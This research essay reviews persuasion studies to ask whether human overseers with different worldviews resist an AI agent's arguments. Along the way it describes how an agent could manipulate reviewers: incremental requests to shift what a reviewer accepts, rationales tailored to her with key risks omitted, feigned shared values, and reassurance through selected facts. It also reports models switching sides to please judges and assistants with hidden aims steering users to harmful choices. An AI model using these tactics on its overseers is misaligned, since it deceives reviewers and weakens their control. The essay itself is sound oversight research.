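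An overseer who starts far from an AI's position can end up rejecting it even if the AI's arguments move her as much as they move anyone else. Suppose two reviewers rate a proposal from 0 to 100 and approve it at 50 or above. One starts at 47 and the other at 20, and the AI's argument raises each rating by five points. The first reviewer ends at 52 and approves, while the second ends at 25 and refuses. The argument moved both equally, but the second had further to go, and six such arguments would win her approval if their effects added up. She would also have refused a sound proposal backed by an equally persuasive argument, so her distance makes her more cautious but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

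The most detailed tests are three experiments in Guess and Coppock (2018), *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The sample sizes below include corrections from the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

In the first experiment, researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented study suggesting that gun control either reduced deaths and assaults or increased them, and a control group saw neither. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them and by 2 points, which could be chance, among people who had opposed them. So the people further from the message moved more. Evidence in favour of gun control had no clear effect on either side, and neither kind of evidence shifted an index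 of more specific gun policies.

The second, with 1,169 online workers, used pairs of videos about raising the minimum wage. The third, with 686, repeated a well-known experiment on the death penalty, but varied the evidence. Participants who clearly supported or opposed the death penalty read two invented research reports that found it reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two reports that it reduced crime ended up about one point higher on a 7-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two reports that it increased crime. Support for the death penalty itself moved less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

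Across Guess and Coppock's three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. When they divided people by party, ideology, how extreme their views were and how important they found the issue, the effects differed mildly in size and no group moved in the opposite direction.

### Do arguments backfire?

If unwelcome arguments strengthened people's existing views, an overseer whose worldview is far from an AI's would be very safe from its persuasion. The classic evidence for this backfire effect is a death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), which Guess and Coppock later repeated. Students on both sides of the issue read the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its original view. But the experiment had no comparison group that read different evidence, and it relied on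 the students' own reports of how their views had changed.

Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that corrections of false news stories, including one about weapons in Iraq, could backfire. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter then ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire in only one. Average results can't rule out a backfire in particular individuals, because a few people moving away from the correction would be outweighed by many moving toward it. Guess and Coppock suspect that the idea spread partly because a study can demonstrate a backfire but can never fully demonstrate that there wasn't one.

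Hostile arguments may still backfire. *Confronting Core Issues* reports an experiment in which participants named the political positions that mattered most to them, and the language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments against each participant's positions. Participants became more entrenched only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. An AI system seeking approval would have little reason to write that way.

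People often confuse disliking an argument with resisting it. In an earlier draft of his book, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a border wall. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, and her support for the wall falls from 2 to 1. But her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of what he said about security was new to her. She would probably tell a friend that he hadn't convinced her of anything. A company that asked its reviewers whether the agent's arguments had swayed them could get similarly unreliable answers.

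### Room to move

It is hard to compare how much two groups move because opinion scales have ends. Someone at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points, while someone at 20 can rise by 80. If an argument moves each of them a tenth of the remaining distance to 100, the first gains one point and the second gains eight. The second person then looks eight times as easy to persuade, although both moved the same fraction of the distance available. If both instead gain five points, the first has covered half of the remaining distance and the second only a sixteenth, so by that measure the person who started further away resisted much better.

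The minimum wage experiment shows how much this matters. Participants gave their preferred minimum wage, from $0 to $25, and rated how strongly they favoured an increase on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares people who watched two videos in favour of a higher wage with people who watched one for and one against.

| Question | Opponents: change | Opponents: share of room used | Supporters: change | Supporters: share of room used |
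|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred wage | $6.89, up $0.43 | 2% | $11.99, up $1.31 | 10% |
| Support for an increase | 2.97, up 0.86 | 21% | 6.34, up 0.29 | 44% |

Supporters moved three times as far as opponents on the wage question, but the same opponents moved three times as far as the same supporters on the support question. These figures are rough because they come from only 343 opponents and 470 supporters, and the opponents' $0.43 shift on the wage question could be due to chance. Still, anyone who had asked only one of the two questions could have reached the wrong conclusion about who was easier to move.

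Measured as a share of the room they had to move, supporters moved more on both questions, which would mean that distance offers some protection. But nobody knows whether points or shares better reflect what happens in a person's mind. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asks whether movement still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. He also acknowledges Coppock's reply that equal changes in underlying opinion can produce unequal changes in survey answers.

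Counting bad approvals would avoid part of this difficulty. A reviewer either approves or refuses, so nobody has to decide how large a change one point on an opinion scale represents.

### Why the older and newer experiments disagree

One reason is that the experiments varied different things. In the sleep experiment, people began with similar opinions, and researchers varied how far the message was from those opinions. The survey experiments gave the same message to people with different opinions. They are more relevant to choosing an overseer, because candidates also differ in their views. But supporters and opponents of gun control also differ in many other ways.

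The claims also differed in how extreme they were. A flat tax and a higher minimum wage are familiar proposals that many people support, but hardly anyone recommends going without sleep. If opinion change increases with distance from a person's own view and drops only at very large distances, experiments with ordinary political arguments would rarely use claims extreme enough to show the drop. The modern results therefore don't refute the older curve, and they suggest that even bitter everyday disagreements fall well short of the point where people stop responding.

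The sleep experiment split its readers across nine recommendations and two writers, so the expert's drop at zero hours depends on one small group. The survey experiments had hundreds or thousands of participants and found the same direction of change on many issues. They give much stronger evidence on whether people move at all than on how much less people move when their own view is far from the argument.

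The survey experiments also have limits. Participants all received the same messages and had to read or watch them, whereas a reviewer can close the window. Coppock sets aside group cues, messages that tell people which party or group supports a position, because these often do push opposing sides apart. A distant overseer may treat the AI as such a cue and reject a proposal because of where it comes from. That would reflect distrust of the source more than distance from the argument.

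That last limit matters most for AI, because an AI system can choose how far from the overseer's opinion to start. A First Look, a communication textbook, uses social judgement theory to advise persuaders. It recommends a message at the very edge of what the audience accepts or doesn't mind, and describes persuasion as "a gradual process consisting of small movements". An agent that wanted all the logs deleted could ask the reviewer who wants to keep 80% of them to keep 65%, wait until that seemed normal, and then propose 50%. If her acceptable range moved with her opinion, no single request would be far from her view, even if the agent's goal was far from it at the start.

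## Are people harder to move when they think the persuader does not share their values?

A reviewer may also resist an argument because of who is making it. Dana, the sceptical reviewer, already agrees with the agent about the logging rule, but she is suspicious of the people who built the agent, and this could make her hesitate over a request she would quickly grant a colleague. Researchers can vary how far the persuader's values seem to be from the reviewer's while keeping the argument the same.

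### Similarity and expertise

Simons, Berkowitz and Moyer reviewed the early experiments in 1970 and concluded that similarity doesn't always make a speaker more persuasive. A shared trait helps if the listener thinks it is relevant to the question. A difference can also help if it suggests that the speaker knows more than the listener.

Later research often treats similarity as part of what makes a speaker credible. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) summarise this view: credibility includes knowledge, honesty and impartiality, and people tend to see these qualities in members of their own group and deny them to outsiders. People may therefore see an AI agent as knowledgeable but not as honest or impartial. Dana may think the agent understands the software far better than she does and still suspect that it wants something she doesn't.

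How much it should matter that a speaker seems to share your values, or seems competent, depends on the question. Someone choosing a restaurant is wise to ask a friend with similar tastes. Whether a system will fail without its logs is a question of fact, so competence should count for more, provided the speaker is honest. Most approval requests involve both facts and values, since the reviewer has to judge how likely a failure is and how bad it would be.

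People often rely on such impressions instead of weighing the argument. Chaiken (1980) cites experiments in which people agreed or disagreed with a message mainly because of cues such as the speaker's credibility. Most theories of persuasion predict that credibility matters more when people have little ability or motivation to think about a message, according to *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010). If so, a reviewer with 200 requests in her queue would rely heavily on her impression of the agent, and a bad impression would make her refuse more requests, including sound ones.

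### Experts with visible values

Kahan and colleagues tested how a speaker's apparent values mattered in a dispute over vaccinating all American girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. They first measured the values of 1,538 adults on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see the most risk in the vaccine and egalitarian communitarians to see the least, because the programme seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms and took a decision away from individuals.

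Some participants read no arguments, and others read one argument for the programme and one against, with no authors named. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments under the photographs of two invented professors, each with a list of invented books. One professor's titles included "The War on American Manhood", and another's included "Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia". All the professors were white men, so that race and gender couldn't affect the results. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random.

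The table gives perceived risk on a scale from 1 to 4, as estimated by a statistical model for a typical member of each group.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| An expert with the reader's values takes the side the reader leans towards, and an opposed expert takes the other | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
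| Both experts are equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| An expert with the reader's values takes the side the reader leans against, and an opposed expert takes the other | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Swapping the experts while keeping the arguments the same moved each group by about a third of a point. This shrank the gap between the groups from 0.83 to 0.16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The rows with experts come from a later wave of the survey, so it is safer to compare them with each other than with the first two rows.

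The arguments presented without authors also widened the gap between the groups, but both groups saw more risk after reading them. This fits the survey experiments in which people with opposing views changed their views in the same direction by different amounts.

The experiment shows that a persuader's apparent values can change how much weight people give an argument. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who hears only from an AI agent. Each participant heard from two experts, so someone who distrusted one could side with the other, and the researchers measured which expert was closer to the participant's values. The experts' values were also plainly relevant to a dispute about sex and government power, whereas an agent's apparent opinion of feminism has little bearing on a question about server logs.

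### When a person's own side disagrees

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Participants saw their own leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both or neither, and then gave their opinion on a seven-point scale.

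*Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a study in which Trump voters read a message against waterboarding terrorism suspects. It said that the CIA itself had concluded that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of the voters also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. Across the issues studied, learning their leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up.

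To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.3 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 0.4. Someone who sees both finishes 0.1 points lower than she started, which looks like resistance to the message. But without the message she would have finished 0.4 points lower, so it raised her support by 0.3 points, as much as it would have raised anyone else's.

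This distinction affects what a persuader can gain from an overseer. If Dana's security team opposes dropping the logging rule, she may well refuse the agent's request. But the agent's argument would still move her towards approval, and a few more arguments might outweigh the team's objection.

The two results are compatible because Kahan's team varied who was speaking, while Tappin's team varied whether a trusted third party disagreed with the message. Distrust of the speaker could give a person a reason to think he is lying about the CIA. Knowing that her own side disagrees gives her a reason to reject his conclusion, but not to think he is lying.

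Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that other messages might have produced different results. Their participants also saw the leader's position without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually supply.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of two large experiments with American adults, reports that knowing about a policy helps voters move beyond reflexive party loyalty. If the same is true of software review, a reviewer who understands the logging system would care less about which side the agent seems to be on, and any protection that perceived distance provides would be strongest for the reviewers who know least.

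*Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who know their own party's view still consider the other party's position when they can answer on a continuous scale. This result may not apply to a reviewer who can only approve or reject.

### Telling people that the AI favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran the closest test with an AI in December 2025 and January 2026. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in a three-round conversation, knowing that they were talking to ChatGPT. The researchers told the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

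Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. One group saw no information about bias. Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and that developers try to correct this. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

The fourth group read that warning along with some facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The facts and photographs were genuine, but by choosing which ones to show, the researchers could make the same model seem opposed to either party.

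Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 points after the lighter party warning, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one. The lighter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9 to 35%) and the stronger one by 28% (16 to 40%). The general warning had no detectable effect.

Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief completely, either by no longer agreeing with it at all or by choosing the economists' statement. With the stronger warning, that share fell to 22.1%. This measure resembles an overseer's decision more than the average change does, because a reviewer who becomes slightly less opposed to a request still refuses it.

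DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined how the warning worked. Distrustful people might have stopped paying attention or dismissed what the model wrote. To check, they had another AI model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person argued more. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. This is mostly encouraging for an overseer, since someone who raises objections may find a real flaw. But an adaptive persuader can also learn from those objections what it still has to answer.

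The effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans. It also appeared when the mistaken belief contradicted the participant's own party's position, which suggests people were reacting to the model's supposed allegiance, not just defending their party's policies. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic reacted much like the others, so this experiment is not evidence that knowledge makes perceived distance matter less. However, self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge.

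In a randomised test, AI persuaded people less when they thought it did not share their views, but most of the effect remained. More than a fifth of participants completely abandoned a belief they had held minutes earlier, even after reading that the model leaned towards their opponents and seeing a picture of its maker with one of them. The conversation was short and used a single model, which newer ones have since overtaken. The model wasn't told about the warnings, so nothing prompted it to address participants' distrust unless they brought it up.

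A more serious limitation is that the model argued for the consensus among economists. The people who resisted kept a belief that most economists consider wrong, so by that standard the warning made their judgement worse. The model never argued for a false belief, so the experiment can't show whether suspicion would have protected people from adopting one.

Suppose the warning had the same effect on unsound arguments as on sound ones, and that a reviewer changed her mind as often as these participants did. Of 1,000 requests she was initially inclined to refuse, 900 are sound and 100 are not. Without a warning, she would approve about 310 sound requests and 34 unsound ones. With the stronger warning, she would approve about 199 sound requests and 22 unsound ones. The company would avoid 12 unsound requests and lose 111 sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage approving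 an unsound request does, but the warning wouldn't have improved her ability to tell sound requests from unsound ones.

### Borrowing the listener's values

If people resist a persuader who seems to have different values, the persuader can try to seem more like them. One technique is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the listener's moral values instead of the values that usually support it. An agent that wanted to drop the logging rule might tell a conservative reviewer that the rule is needless bureaucracy and tell a progressive reviewer that it threatens users' privacy.

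Some experiments support the technique. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 597 American conservatives. Messages that presented masks as a way to protect the community and America reduced anti-mask beliefs compared with messages on an unrelated subject. This comparison doesn't show whether the reframed messages worked better than an ordinary argument for masks would have.

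In the earlier *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg report that, in two experiments, moral reframing weakened people's support for their preferred candidate in the 2016 presidential election. But in the second experiment, the key statistical test, for whether liberals and conservatives responded differently to the different moral arguments, was not significant on two of three measures and only marginally significant on the third.

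*Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) reports less favourable results. In an experiment with 715 American adults, matching a message to the reader's moral values didn't increase support for climate policy or make the message seem more effective, though a mismatch made it seem less effective. Avoiding a mismatch may therefore help a persuader more than matching the reader's values does.

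*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that an early series of experiments supported some effect of reframing but left open whether conservatives would also have responded to moral arguments that researchers associate with liberals, in which case tailoring the argument to them was unnecessary. Similarly, the research notes *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes* report that a large 2026 study of climate messages found significant differences between the parties in only 12 of 90 tests. Chance alone would produce four or five at the usual significance threshold.

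There seems to be no meta-analysis of moral reframing alone. The closest, by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), combined 702 experiments on matching messages to people's goals, needs or values. AI messages tailored to individuals have generally been only slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

*Putting morality to work*, a dissertation on messages to conservative Christians about safe-sex education and COVID-19 boosters, found that reframing a message to fit values guessed from someone's group may sometimes provoke anger and counter-arguing. An agent that has talked to a reviewer for months would have less need to guess the reviewer's values.

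Reframing may also change how readers see the speaker. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites earlier research suggesting that reframed messages work partly because they fit readers' values and partly because readers think the message comes from their own group. If so, reframing reduces the distance readers perceive between themselves and the persuader, even when the persuader's aim stays the same.

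An AI system can seem to share a person's values without making a moral argument. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) list mirroring a person's emotions and behaviour, flattery and agreement with the person's views among the ways a model can build trust. They cite evidence that people enjoy an interaction more when an AI system mimics them. They also hypothesise that a model could build trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests, but call for more research on this.

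They also point out that personalising an argument isn't in itself manipulative. An agent that explains a change to a security engineer in terms of security may be giving her the information she needs. It manipulates her if it hides the considerations that would make her refuse.

### Models that choose the judge's side

AI models readily take a judge's values into account. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) questioned four models repeatedly about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which all four gave consistent answers. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with its earlier answer, and asked which side it would rather defend before that judge. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards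 vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely did so when the researchers gave them no description of the judge. This happened both in debates against another model and in consultancies, where a single model argues its case unopposed and answers the judge's questions, much as an agent does with a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies than in debates.

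The experiment doesn't show that switching sides would have persuaded the kind of judge described to the models. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made the decisions, and it was instructed to be objective rather than play that character. The models were more persuasive to Haiku when they defended their original positions, so switching sides to suit the described judge could have made them less persuasive.

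The models could also choose which side to argue, and because they were instructed to win, it made sense to pick the easier one. An agent that wants the logging rule removed has to argue for removal, so it would need to find reasons that suit the reviewer. That task is harder, and Carro and colleagues didn't test it. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested come closer in one respect, since they changed the political opinions they expressed after learning the asker's party, but they weren't trying to get a proposal approved.

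### What follows if the protection is only a perception

If suspicion is what protects reviewers from persuasion, a company doesn't need to search for reviewers with unusual worldviews. It could tell any reviewer about a specific conflict of interest, for example that the agent's training rewarded it for finishing quickly but not for keeping records. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a general notice about AI bias wouldn't be enough. But they tested warnings about political parties, so we can only guess whether a warning about an agent's incentives would work better.

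Such a warning should also be true. The party warnings worked on both Republicans and Democrats, even though they suggested opposite things about the same model. If selected facts can make a reviewer suspicious, a different selection can presumably reassure her. An agent with hidden aims has good reason to try this, and it may have months of conversation to do so.

People can quickly stop believing that a persuader shares their values once they learn about the persuader's interests. Kahan and colleagues describe how Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. His support might have reassured other conservatives, but people soon learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his re-election campaign. In the uproar, the state legislature overturned the order.

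A company could look for similar evidence about its agent by submitting the same request under two invented reviewer profiles, one like Dana's and one like her liberal colleague's, and comparing the rationales the agent writes. Different wording would be harmless, but if only one version mentioned that the change would make security failures harder to trace, the company would have found an omission that neither reviewer could have noticed on her own. The company could also withhold reviewers' names, politics and past decisions from the agent, though this would make its explanations less useful to them.

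## Do AI persuaders move some groups of people less than others?

A company can't easily measure its reviewers' values, but it can find out their age, country and perhaps their party or religion. These traits are only a stand-in for how far a reviewer's values are from the AI's, but they would still be useful for choosing overseers if AI systems reliably persuaded some groups less than others.

Several large experiments have recorded people's opinions before and after a conversation with an AI persuader. Most differences between groups were small or uncertain. Some of the larger differences were evidence against the single-overseer claim, because the people further from the AI's argument changed their opinions more.

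### Opponents and supporters

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a statement about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance, so some people heard arguments for what they already believed. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

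On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points towards the AI's position. Among people who had disagreed with that position, the effect was 15.2 points. The researchers also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective model, instructions, training and personal information. The effect rose to 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among those who had disagreed. (The *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of about 12 points seems to match the most persuasive single model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025.)

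Opponents look easier to persuade than supporters here, but they also had more room to move. If half the participants disagreed at the start, the other half must have moved about 3.6 points to bring the average down to 9.4. The table uses three invented pairs of starting points to show how far each half would have moved if everyone had covered the same share of their available distance.

| Average starting points | Opponents' movement | Supporters' movement |
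|---|---|---|
| Opponents 30, supporters 70 | 13.2 | 5.6 |
| Opponents 25, supporters 75 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Opponents 20, supporters 80 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| Actual result, if half disagreed | 15.2 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, room to move explains between two-thirds and nearly all of the gap. Opponents showed no sign of resisting better, since in all three cases they covered at least as large a share of their available distance as supporters did. But supporters covered the larger share in Guess and Coppock's test of minimum wage videos.

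An overseer who approves proposals she rates at 50 or above would approve a proposal after a 15.2-point increase if she started at 35, and after a 26.1-point increase if she started at 24.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* in the same month, includes an experiment that largely avoids the problem of limited room to move. The AI argued against the views of both strong opponents and strong supporters of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, so each group had most of the scale to move across. Compared with control groups, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it.

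There were only 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters, so the difference between them is of borderline statistical significance. It might also come more from the arguments than from the people. For example, the case for legalising psychedelics may have been newer to opponents than the case against it was to supporters.

### Left and right

Most AI models lean left by American standards, so if an overseer whose worldview is far from an AI's resists its persuasion better, American conservatives should be harder for these models to persuade. Lin and colleagues' election experiments test this fairly because voters on each side could talk to a model that argued for either candidate.

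The researchers randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then measured their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In the American presidential election, people who talked to the pro-Trump model ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris model. The equivalent gaps were 10.0 points in the Canadian election and 9.9 in the Polish one.

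In Canada and Poland, the size of this gap didn't depend detectably on which candidate people initially preferred. In the United States, it was slightly larger among people who leaned towards Trump. The statistical model implies a gap of about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation to Trump's side of the average, and 2.1 points for someone equally far to Harris's side. Lin and colleagues note that the American conversations mostly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters, so the pro-Harris model was probably slightly better at persuading Trump supporters than the pro-Trump model was at persuading Harris supporters. If so, the voters further from the usual politics of AI models were slightly easier to persuade, though a difference of 1.6 points would hardly matter in choosing a reviewer.

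The models also affected people who already supported the candidate the model argued for. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump model, and Harris supporters 2.4 points more likely after talking to the pro-Harris one.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Its two experiments included 19,145 people in total. In the second, the models argued against each participant's view on either a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. People who opposed the proposal heard arguments for it, which is the more Democratic position, and people who supported it heard arguments against it. The table shows the persuasion effect, which is the change, in percentage points, in the share of people taking the AI's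 side.

| Model | Arguing for the Democratic position | Arguing for the Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 8 |

All four models were about twice as persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. People who held the conservative view therefore moved more than people who held the liberal view, which is the reverse of what the single-overseer claim predicts. But the two groups heard different arguments. Chen and colleagues say the models may be better at arguing for Democratic positions, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, the participants may have been unusual, or the result may be due to the two issues.

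Grok showed the same pattern, although it leans less to the left than the other models in most tests. This is slight evidence against the idea that the models were just better at arguing for what they already tend to say. It is hard to conclude more from people's views on only two issues, tuition fees and the minimum wage, and those views would be a narrow basis for hiring liberals as overseers.

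*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) gave liberals and conservatives a more similar task. In its first experiment, 811 Americans with a clear opinion on US support for Ukraine talked to a chatbot for up to six minutes. One version tried to move them to the middle of a 7-point scale, whichever side they started on, and a neutral version tried to leave their opinion unchanged. The persuasive version brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the neutral one did.

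Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, concludes that the chatbot was equally effective for liberals and conservatives. His result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because the statistical model he reports compares how much each group changed across both versions of the chatbot combined and doesn't estimate the persuasive version's effect separately for each group. Conservatives could have moved more with the persuasive version and less with the neutral one, and the comparison would still have found no difference.

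People of different politics also seem to find the same speakers persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 3,234 people in Britain to compare excerpts from debates about government intervention. The debaters were 13 students and nine versions of AI systems, and the raters placed every AI version above every student.

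The researchers then ranked the debaters separately for each group of raters. Of the 231 possible pairs among the 22 debaters, left-leaning raters put 7 in a different order from the overall ranking, centrists 8 and right-leaning raters 25. The overall ranking includes each group's own votes, and nearly half the raters were left-leaning, so this comparison makes the left look more typical than it is. The right-leaning group was also much smaller, which makes its ranking less stable.

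Individual raters often disagreed about which of two excerpts was more persuasive. Their agreement was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two left-leaning people could therefore easily react differently to the same argument, even though the left and the right as groups produced similar rankings. However, the raters were judging other people's debates, and Robinson and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

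Right-leaning raters' rankings also came closest to a second ranking, based on which debaters had conceded or withdrawn their original claim. This could mean that these raters paid more attention to logic and less to style, which would be valuable in an overseer. But the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance, and the AI systems judged for themselves whether they had lost. The researchers recommend treating the result as a hypothesis for a larger study.

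### Does each group need its own argument?

If conservatives and progressives were persuaded by very different arguments, telling an AI system which kind of person it was talking to would make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. They told some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with nine further facts about each participant, including age, gender, ideology and party. They also trained a separate model to use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

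Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method in any experiment added more than one point. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, turning personalisation off reduced the effect by 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, moral reframing was less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence.

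Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally easy to persuade. Suppose every argument moves Dana, the sceptical reviewer, by 2 points and her liberal colleague by 10. Knowing which of them it was talking to wouldn't help the AI choose an argument, even though Dana is much harder to persuade. The benefit may also have been small because the models made poor use of the information they had.

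The result matters more directly for the panel claim because, if the same facts persuade people of different ages and parties, an AI system may not need a separate argument for each member of a mixed panel.

### Age, trust in AI and self-esteem

Lin and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted who would move most. They used a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits participants into smaller groups between which the conversation's effect differs. It then ranks traits by how often it split on them, giving more weight to earlier splits. The researchers gave it 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including income, education, ideology and belief in God.

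The algorithm ranked trust in AI as the most useful trait in Canada, where people who trusted AI more moved further, and age as the most useful in Poland, where older people moved less. The researchers describe both searches as exploratory, and a trait can rank first without making a large difference. A trait that strongly protected people everywhere would probably have ranked first in both countries.

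There are hints of age differences in two other studies. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, people 40 years older ended up about a third of a point further from the middle, other things being equal. That is nearly as large as the effect of the persuasive chatbot, but the estimate again combines people who talked to either version. In Robinson and colleagues' study, raters over 70 ordered 51 of the 231 pairs of debaters differently from the overall ranking, more than any other age group, but only 58 raters were over 70. Before relying on this pattern, a company would also need to know why older people moved less. If they moved less because they have long-settled opinions about politics, the pattern may not apply to a new request about software.

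Trust in AI is more relevant to oversight, and it differs from worldview distance. A religious conservative may rely on AI models every day, and a progressive who agrees with them about most things may distrust everything they write because they seem error-prone. Part of trust's effect on persuasion may still come from perceived distance.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at trust in an experiment where 233 people faced hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to an AI assistant that tried to help them, and others to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option.

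In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim. After talking to the helpful assistant, they did so 28% or 36% of the time (the paper gives conflicting figures). Most people rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. People with lower self-esteem made significantly worse financial choices. People who trusted AI more also chose worse, but that result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Sabour and colleagues examined several traits in a small group, so either result could be a coincidence.

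Making people less trusting might not protect them from persuasion, even if trusting people are easier to persuade. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that 403 Americans expressed less of one kind of trust in a chatbot when they thought it was Chinese rather than American, but the chatbot changed their opinions just as much.

### Differences between countries

Most research on AI persuasion uses British and American participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also included Indian participants. The 10,101 participants chose between investments, chose between health supplements or gave their opinion on a public policy. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations, it was also told to use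 manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear.

The countries differed on every outcome the researchers measured. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12.

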